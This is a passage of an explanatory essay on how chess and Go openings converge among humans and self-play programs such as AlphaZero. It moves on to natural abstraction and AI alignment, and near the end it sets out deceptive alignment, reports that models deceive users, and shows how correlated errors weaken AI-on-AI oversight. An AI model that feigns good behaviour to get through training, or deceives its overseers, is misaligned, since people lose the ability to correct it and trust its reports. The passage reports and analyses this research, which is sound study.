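The factor fᵢ depends on how popular the move already is, and is higher for rare moves if players tend to avoid popular ones. The list yᵢ contains the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and how often the top 50 play it. The numbers in βᵢ measure how much each of these matters. A move's expected share is its weight divided by the total weight of all the moves.

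| Position | Games | What the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the queen's pawn | 1,083,146 | The two main replies both did better than copying predicts when rare, and worse when common |
| Caro-Kann Defence, White's third move | 80,890 | White's choice to exchange pawns depended on how well it had done, and it declined as players lost with it |
| Najdorf Sicilian, White's sixth move | 82,557 | A small pawn move at the side of the board (h3) spread in step with its results among the top 50 |

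The preference for rare replies to the queen's pawn was slight, shifting a move's share by at most 1.9 percentage points, but it works against any tendency for one move to take over. A rare move has an advantage because an opponent is less likely to have prepared for it.

The spread of h3 looks like imitation of elite players, but strong chess programs also recommend such moves, and elite players often have teams who study the programs' suggestions. Other players may have followed the elite, the programs or both.

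### When early luck decides

When players copy past games, a move can become traditional by chance. Suppose a position has two equally good replies, A and B, and the records contain one game with each. Every new player picks a past game at random and plays the same reply. Mathematicians model this process as drawing a ball at random from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

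If the first new player copies A, the second finds two games with A and one with B, so the chance of A is now two in three. That first choice gives A a 75% chance of being the long-run favourite. After 100 games, every split from 1 to 99 through 99 to 1 is equally likely, so in about half of such traditions one reply has at least 75 of the games. The split changes little after that. If A leads by 70 to 30, its share will probably settle between 61% and 79%, however many games follow.

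Now suppose A is the better reply and players partly notice, so they are more likely to copy any given game with A than one with B. The table shows how often B is still ahead after 10,000 games.

| How much likelier players are to copy a game with A | Chance that B is ahead |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 50% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 0.04% |

Early luck often outweighs a small advantage but almost never a large one. Real players also analyse positions for themselves and sometimes look for rare moves, so an actual tradition should depend less on its first few games than the urn does on its first few draws.

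Nobody can replay the history of chess, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Some visitors had no information about others' choices, while the rest could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight copies of the site, each with its own counts, which amounted to eight replays from the same start. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made hits harder to predict. The best songs rarely did poorly, but quality only partly determined success.

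*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, in which the researchers reversed the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs, visitors followed the false ranking and made it come true. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, as in the urn, where a large advantage could overcome a bad start.

### Programs that learn from their own games

A program that learns by self-play has no human tradition to copy. It starts with a neural network whose weights are random, and training repeats these steps:

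1. For any position, the network gives a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out hundreds of continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried.
3. The program chooses its move according to how much of the search each one attracted, and plays both sides until the game ends.
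4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone would, so the next games tend to be better.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned partly from human games.

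During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered at least five joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals use. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. In this sequence, a player places a stone deep inside a corner where the opponent holds the 4-4 point. The program later switched to a previously unknown variation.

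DeepMind (2017) described the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. The five joseki are weak evidence of that, because the timeline shows only when each first occurred, and some sequences will occur by chance in millions of games. The 3-3 invasion is better evidence, since for a time the program chose it more often than any other corner sequence.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but the program mastered them only late in training. One plausible reason is that a person can see a ladder as a simple repeating pattern, whereas each layer of the network combines information only from neighbouring points, and a ladder's outcome can depend on a stone on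 the far side of the board.

AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, learned chess in the same way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, found that it discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings and played each of them frequently during training. Some of these matches are weak evidence of convergence. The English Opening, for example, is a single move, and White has only 20 to choose from. The Ruy Lopez on the list is six moves long, counting both players' moves. With about 25 possibilities at each move, there are almost 250 million sequences of that length, so a program would be very unlikely to favour this one by luck.

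### Where runs of AlphaZero disagree

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared the program's training with the history of human chess. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, in bits. An entropy of *H* bits is the variety of 2^*H* equally popular moves, and 2^*H* is called the effective number of moves.

| | Earliest stage | Latest stage |
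|---|---|---|
| Human games | 1.3 (years 1400 to 1800) | 3.7 (end of the twentieth century) |
| AlphaZero, three training runs | 20 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

At first, people almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and they slowly added alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and dropped most of them. The final figures are not strictly comparable, because AlphaZero's training added random noise to its choices, which keeps some weight on every move. The earliest human figure is based on only 135 games. The two trends still clearly run in opposite directions, and according to Beheim, people and AlphaZero ended up favouring many of the same moves in roughly the same proportions.

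AlphaZero acquired its opening knowledge in a short stretch of training. Its move probabilities stayed nearly even for the first 25,000 of a million training steps, but by step 60,000 the combined probability of the four standard replies to the king's pawn opening had risen from 20% to 80%. For White's second move, it briefly tried advancing the queen's pawn, then switched to bringing out a knight, the usual human choice. The timing depends on training settings, such as how often the network that generates the games is updated.

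The runs differed in some respects. In the Ruy Lopez, White brings out a bishop on the third move to attack a knight. Black's traditional answer is to push the a-pawn and challenge the bishop. In the Berlin Defence, Black instead brings out the other knight. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from four random seeds and recorded the probability each final network gave to these replies.

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
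|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Berlin Defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

McGrath and colleagues see no major difference in strength between the two replies, yet each run settled firmly on one of them. Self-play might produce such a split in much the same way as the urn. If the network happens to favour the Berlin Defence early on, the search examines it more and chooses it more often, and training then strengthens that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation, and a small difference in how each network evaluated the resulting positions could have had the same effect. Four runs are also too few to show how often self-play settles on each reply.

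Human players long considered the Berlin Defence slightly inferior, and it became fashionable only after Vladimir Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000. Two of the four AlphaZero runs settled on it without any champion's example, which suggests that its reputation had deterred people more than any real weakness had.

Self-play and human tradition both discard clearly bad moves because they lose games whatever the players' history. A player who gives away a queen for nothing will usually lose, in any training run or any country. When two replies lead to almost the same results, little corrects an early preference for either. Moves that are nearly equal for one generation can become unequal for the next, as stronger players or programs learn to exploit smaller advantages.

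### When the rules change

If common openings result from the structure of the game, different rules should lead to different openings. In seventeenth-century China, Go players had to begin with four stones in fixed positions, so all their games opened alike. Japanese players had abandoned that rule and opened quite differently. Openings also changed in the twentieth century, when tournaments began giving White extra points, called komi, to make up for Black's advantage in moving first. Beheim explains that komi gave White less need to play aggressively and forced Black to play less defensively. But many other things changed in those years, so the new openings were not all due to komi.

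In 2020, Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of nine altered versions of chess. One version banned castling, which moves the king to safety behind its pawns, and another allowed players to capture their own pieces. The preferred openings and the relative values of the pieces changed with the rules. Since the learning method stayed the same, AlphaZero's usual openings cannot come from the method alone.

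### What separately trained Go programs have in common

AlphaGo Zero soon had public counterparts. Volunteers trained Leela Zero on their own computers, Facebook's researchers trained ELF OpenGo, and David Wu developed KataGo, which learns more efficiently. All three play the 3-3 invasion early. Teachers traditionally advised against this because the invader gains a little territory in the corner while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board.

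The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both follow DeepMind's published method, and KataGo builds on it. Leela Zero was also trained on some of ELF OpenGo's games. The programs might therefore all choose the invasion because of their design. But professionals have since adopted it and still use it against opponents who have had years to find a refutation, so the move is probably sound.

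Shared errors are more revealing about design, because the rules of Go cannot be the reason that programs make the same losing mistake. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The method that worked best has three stages:

1. The attacker makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo build a ring around it.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
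3. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses all of it.

The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It won only a few percent of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which it had not trained against. But a strong human player who had studied the attacker's method used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without help from a computer. The programs therefore share the weakness, though the same moves do not exploit it equally well in each.

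Self-play is a likelier cause of the programs' trouble with ring-shaped groups than the type of network. Such rings seldom form when a program plays itself, so mistakes about them have almost no effect on its results in training. Human players rarely see them either, but they can count the empty points next to a group to tell how close it is to capture, whatever its shape. The type of network could still be part of the explanation, since working out that a ring is in danger means following it all the way round, and these programs use convolutional networks, which combine information locally. But researchers later trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it had the same weakness.

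### How people played after the programs arrived

Professionals began studying with strong programs soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Beheim cites Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players made better moves and tried many more new ones between 2018 and 2021. Over a longer period, Beheim found a less dramatic change. The distribution of the first two moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace returned to its earlier level within a few years, and moves three to five showed a similar pattern. No new family of openings appeared, whereas young professionals had introduced many in the 1930s, most of which later fell out of use.

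Beheim concludes that people and programs had converged, treating programs that learned without human games as a natural experiment that could have shown human openings to be wrong. The argument has some force, because professionals had good reason to abandon an opening if the programs refuted it. But Beheim's database excludes all games that involved a program, so the study infers the agreement from how little human play changed instead of measuring it. Two opening moves are also a coarse description, like "insulation" in the discussion of convergent traits. Players can keep those moves and change what follows, which is where Shin and colleagues found the novelty.

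The convergence also came late. Beheim writes that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era. Human openings from 1700 would match those of the programs much less closely than human openings from 2016. Since then, people have learned from programs, so agreement in recent games is no longer independent evidence.

Go openings were also becoming less varied before the programs arrived. They were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and least varied in 2012, after most players had joined a few large ones. Better communication lets good moves spread, but it also lets one community's habits replace another's before anyone has tested both thoroughly.

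### The same moves and the same concepts

Players can agree on a move without having the same concept. Someone who copies h3 from a champion may have no idea what it is for. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. A learner can evidently match good players' choices in most positions without learning what makes them good.

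McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts directly using probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a concept from a network's activity. They chose 209 chess concepts that a computer can calculate. Of these, 93 came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with handwritten rules for evaluating positions. The rest included facts such as whether a side still has both bishops. For each concept, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on new positions. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero to limit how much of the concept the formula could compute itself.

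Probes found many of the concepts in the network. By 64,000 training steps, a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to detect at any stage. When the researchers predicted the network's estimate of who would win using only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the fitted values were close to those beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen.

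AlphaZero also learned chess concepts in a partly human order. The balance of pieces began to influence its estimates at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and piece mobility followed from about 32,000. Before seeing these measurements, Kramnik compared games between successive versions and noticed the same progression from counting pieces to judging attacks on the king.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. The probes' largest errors also show that AlphaZero's and Stockfish's evaluations, which agree in most positions, differ in the middle of an exchange. In twelve test positions, the probe's score was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because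 its search will play out the exchange before scoring. AlphaZero's search does not do this automatically, so its network has to account for the capture.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run and found that the concepts emerged at about the same times and in about the same layers. Separate runs can therefore develop similar concepts even though they may choose different moves, as in the Ruy Lopez. The researchers do not say whether these two runs were among those that disagreed about the Ruy Lopez. They tested only for concepts that people had already defined, so this comparison would miss any other concept that only one run developed.

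*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Its analysis of the network's activity found features in AlphaZero's games that did not occur in human games. The researchers then extracted candidate concepts from complex positions without specifying in advance what to look for. Because these concepts had no names, the researchers taught each one through positions in which AlphaZero's choice of move depended on it. Four of the world's leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on new positions.

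With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from learning a new concept rather than from practice on unusual positions. If they did learn the concepts, earlier players had not missed them because of a limit of the human brain. The researchers suggest that grandmasters have firm prior ideas about which concepts matter, when they apply and how to combine them. These ideas come partly from a tradition that began with almost everyone advancing the king's pawn. Such ideas could keep even very strong players from seriously considering a plan that worked for AlphaZero, which began with no preferences.

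## What convergence would mean for AI alignment

AlphaZero had chess concepts that grandmasters lacked but could apparently learn. Alignment researchers want to find human concepts inside AI systems, partly to understand those systems. Another reason, according to *Convergence of abstractions*, is that people value things like health and freedom, and an AI needs those concepts to pursue those values.

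### The hopeful argument

John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into claims that correspond to the first three steps below. The fourth step turns them into an argument about alignment.

1. The world allows compact summaries of what matters at a distance.
2. A wide variety of learners find roughly the same summaries.
3. Everyday human concepts, including the things people care about, are among them.
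4. A capable AI will therefore contain usable versions of these concepts, and developers can make one of them its goal.

The case for compact summaries is strongest in physics. In a box of gas, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, until only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) stresses that this applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person. Few everyday concepts have such a clear explanation. One reader of Wentworth's 2021 post objected that short summaries are much less effective in the social sciences, whose subject matter is closer to human values than gases are.

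To support the claim about learners, Wentworth points to how children learn words. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures made of 1,000 black or white dots, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would have to see every picture's label. Children need one or two examples, so in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he infers that they already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. But the list might be short because of how human brains work, in which case an AI could have a different list.

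There may also be several good sets of concepts. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is a single best set. Another gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow their progress by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, used to maps, thought the island was an emergency refuge. If only the weaker claim is true, an AI might have human concepts among many others, and researchers would have to pick them out.

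Wentworth notes that people care about trees and other people, not the states of quantum fields. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he gave a 70% chance that many kinds of system trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later explained that by "human values" he had meant the things people value, and raised the figure to at least 85%. He said he was less sure about the values themselves.

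Wentworth was least confident about the last step. *Alignment By Default* describes a scenario in which developers first train a network to predict, then train it further on human feedback. Raters may approve answers that are confident but wrong, so the network could learn to do either what people value or what raters approve. Wentworth hoped it would use the concept of human values it already had. For that to happen, the feedback would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how they differ from what raters approve, and he warned that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the network has the concept, about 10% overall, and perhaps half that in the long term.

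His later plan depends less on luck. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), researchers would look through an AI's concepts for a good goal, then write that goal into whatever part of the system searches for plans. This requires knowing how networks represent concepts. The 2025 update concedes that the theory of natural latents explains a lot about which information learners pass around but much less about how they represent it.

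### Agreement that breaks under pressure

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that learners often form the same concepts but doubts that this makes those concepts features of the world. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. The post predicts that learners will form the same concepts when they have similar data, similar pressures and few workable solutions. Aliens would probably have arithmetic and solid objects, but would share our concepts of apples and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

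Its main evidence comes from the image classifiers that matched human judgements on ordinary photographs but not on slightly altered ones, until their designers had them process several resolutions at once. The post raises the concern that an AI's concept of goodness might likewise match the human one in familiar cases but differ from it when the AI optimises for its own concept.

The more plans an AI searches, the more likely it is to find an error in its concept of a good plan, even if the concept is no less accurate. Suppose an AI judges plans as people would, except that it wildly overrates one bad plan in a million. If it picks the best of ten plans, the chance that an overrated one is among them is one in 100,000. If it picks the best of ten million, that chance is 99.995%, and the AI chooses an overrated plan whenever there is one.

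Small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives a bound for this case. Let U(x) be how good plan x really is, and V(x) the AI's estimate, which is never wrong by more than ε. If x* is the best plan and x′ is the one the AI prefers, then

U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. Alignment therefore depends on the worst disagreement the AI can reach, whereas most measures of similarity between networks report an average over ordinary inputs. A high average score is compatible with either case.

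Human concepts have failed in new situations too. A commenter on the 2021 post recalls that American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. Nobody had to decide how far up ownership went until aeroplanes arrived, and then the law had to change.

One reply to the 2026 post is that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use little time and memory, apply to almost every learner. If these two pressures are enough to produce a concept, almost any capable learner should have it, and the distinction between "natural" and "convergent" matters much less. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon.

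The reply is convincing for concepts like solid objects. The image classifiers do not clearly refute it, because they only had to label photographs. A learner that had to predict what people do with altered pictures would benefit from learning the human categories. But nobody has shown how many human concepts would emerge from prediction and economy alone.

Today's language models also learn from human text. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that these models are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. For alignment, a copied concept may be as useful as one the model discovered, provided it covers the same cases. Where the concept came from matters more if later systems learn mainly from their own experience, because human text would no longer keep their concepts close to human ones.

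### Whether goodness is a natural concept

The person whose reply called the pressures universal also guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction. According to a comment on the 2021 post, moral concepts may be harder than physical ones because the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts, which came from a long and path-dependent evolutionary history.

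Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, writes in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that he would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. But he expects AI and human concepts to differ much more when their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, as with "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might have no such concept, or might sort problems by which of several methods solves them. Yudkowsky thinks human values also depend heavily on the workings of the mind that holds them.

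A learner can still have good reason to model concepts that depend on someone else's mind. Another commenter argues that an AI that predicts people will need to represent their values, and even what they would value after more thought, just as someone predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics test benefits from knowing the right answers. Concepts are also more useful to learn when influential people act on them. For example, an AI needs some grasp of what judges consider just to predict a court's decisions well.

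This argument supports a concept of what people value, which may differ from what is good. Wentworth distinguishes the two in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025). Even if moral truths exist, learners may not find them. *Moral realism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some mechanism would have to cause learners to converge on them.

In *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) took the optimistic side. He believes that leading models grasped a natural abstraction of goodness somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. His opponent replied that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt.

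Dalrymple said that long conversations with language models had restored his confidence. This is weak evidence because models adapt to the person they are talking to, as both participants acknowledged. A better test would give differently trained models the same unfamiliar moral problems, in several wordings, and check whether their answers agreed across both wordings and models.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

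A learner can have a concept without acting on it. As one reply to the 2026 post points out, people have the concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor altruistic. To cheat a victim, a con artist needs to understand well what the victim wants. Dalrymple accepts that models in 2026 often try to deceive users, and says they are not reliably good, though he thinks they understand goodness.

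Yudkowsky suspects that his main disagreement with Wentworth is about this step. Even if an AI contains an adequate version of a human concept, he doubts that machine learning can reliably make it the AI's goal. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do so either, so he hopes to write the goal in directly. Convergence still matters a great deal to Wentworth. He gives natural abstraction a 10% to 20% chance of basically failing. If it did, he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable, because people could not express even their instructions faithfully in the AI's terms.

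Some evidence bears on models' preferences and not just their concepts. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ that best explained the model's choices:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ turns the gap between two values into a probability, using a bell curve. More capable models made more consistent choices and had more similar values.

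The growing consistency could explain some of the growing similarity. If two models have identical preferences but half the variation in each one's measured values is noise, those values will correlate at only 0.5. If noise makes up a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the preferences have not changed. Shared training text and similar feedback from human raters could also explain some of the similarity.

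The method also forces the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that such preferences largely disappeared when the model could say that it was indifferent. Models that give the same answers to a questionnaire may also still pursue different outcomes when they act. If their preferences are converging, that is good news only if people would endorse those preferences.

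### Whether the route through training matters

Even if every capable model learns what people want, separate training runs might give models different goals. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discussed this in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He compared three models that would all behave well in training:

- One has the intended goal built in.
- One looks up what people want in its own model of the world, and pursues that.
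- One has some other goal, and behaves well because it has worked out that this will get it through training unchanged. This is deceptive alignment.

If training reaches the same result whatever its route, one can predict that result from the objective and from which solution is simplest. Hubinger argued that simplicity favours a deceptive model, which behaves well in training only to serve a different goal. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well, so its goal can be very short, while a built-in description of everything people want would be long. A model that looks up what people want needs only a pointer to the right concept, and natural abstraction would shorten that pointer by making the concept compact and distinct. If training favours fast computation, the deceptive model is at a disadvantage because it has to do extra reasoning about how to get through training.

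If the result of training depends on the route, the order in which a model learns things matters. A model that acquires the intended goal before it understands its own training may keep that goal. One that understands its training while its goal is still a rough approximation may start behaving well for strategic reasons, leaving training no bad behaviour to correct. Hubinger thought deception was likely by default whether or not the route matters, but the remedies differ. If the route matters, developers would need to watch and shape the early stages of training, whereas if different routes converge, they would do better to change the objective or the kind of solution that training favours.

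One commenter on the 2025 update attributes path dependence to the fact that training searches only through small changes to the current weights. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, the number of steps needed to find it grows like e^(1000c), where c is a constant. If the network can build it from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number grows like e^(50c). Networks should therefore learn what they can assemble in small, useful steps. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, and the argument doesn't imply that runs must differ, since the same first steps may be easiest in every run.

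Experiments on small networks suggest that whether training runs converge depends on what one measures. Well-trained runs usually score about the same but may still follow different rules, as the 100 BERT networks did. The same would be true of honest and deceptive models, which behave alike in training and differ only outside it.

If the outcome varies from run to run, one safe model is only weak evidence that the next will be safe. Even 20 safe runs in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Each new model would need its own tests, including tests designed to distinguish good behaviour from strategic imitation of it.

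### When models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, and convergence can weaken these checks by making models miss the same errors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second checker catches less than half of the errors that the first misses.

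Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

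Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right should agree on about 81% of them if their errors are independent. If they actually agree on 87%, the corrected score is 0.30. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, not just their top choices.)

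The researchers then tested two kinds of oversight. When models judged other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more if the two had initially made different mistakes. Both results suggest choosing a supervisor that differs from the model it supervises.

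Part of the trend may come from faulty tests. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 3% of questions, and good models all give the true answer to those questions. Those questions make up a tenth of the apparent errors for models that score 70%, but three-tenths for models that score 90%. Faulty tests don't explain the bias in judging as easily. Shared blind spots would be most dangerous where people cannot check the answer themselves, which is where they most need help from AI.

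### Carrying findings from one model to another

Similarity between models weakens oversight, but it would also help interpretability researchers. If models converged completely, a researcher who found how one model represents deception could look for the same representation in every other model. The table shows how much work researchers could save if models converged only partly.

| What separate models share | What researchers can reuse | What they have to redo |
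|---|---|---|
| Features and the way the model uses them | Methods for detecting and changing a concept | The translation between the two models' activity |
| A general method, but not its details | An idea of what algorithm to look for | Finding the parts that carry it out |
| Broad groupings of cases | A reason to expect the concept to be there | Locating it and checking exactly which cases it covers |
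| Behaviour only | Tests of behaviour | The whole internal analysis |

Even networks of the same design need a translation between them if they are trained separately. The networks that learned modular addition seem to belong in the second row, since their circles varied with the random seed. Language models and image networks are closer to the third row. Cárdenas Piepereit's experiment suggested that activity translated from one model may also have little effect in another.

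A detector that works on one model is therefore a good starting point for the next, but researchers have to test it again on cases where the concept is present without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse. For deception, these cases include true statements chosen to mislead and honest mistakes. A detector that had only learned to recognise false statements would misclassify both.
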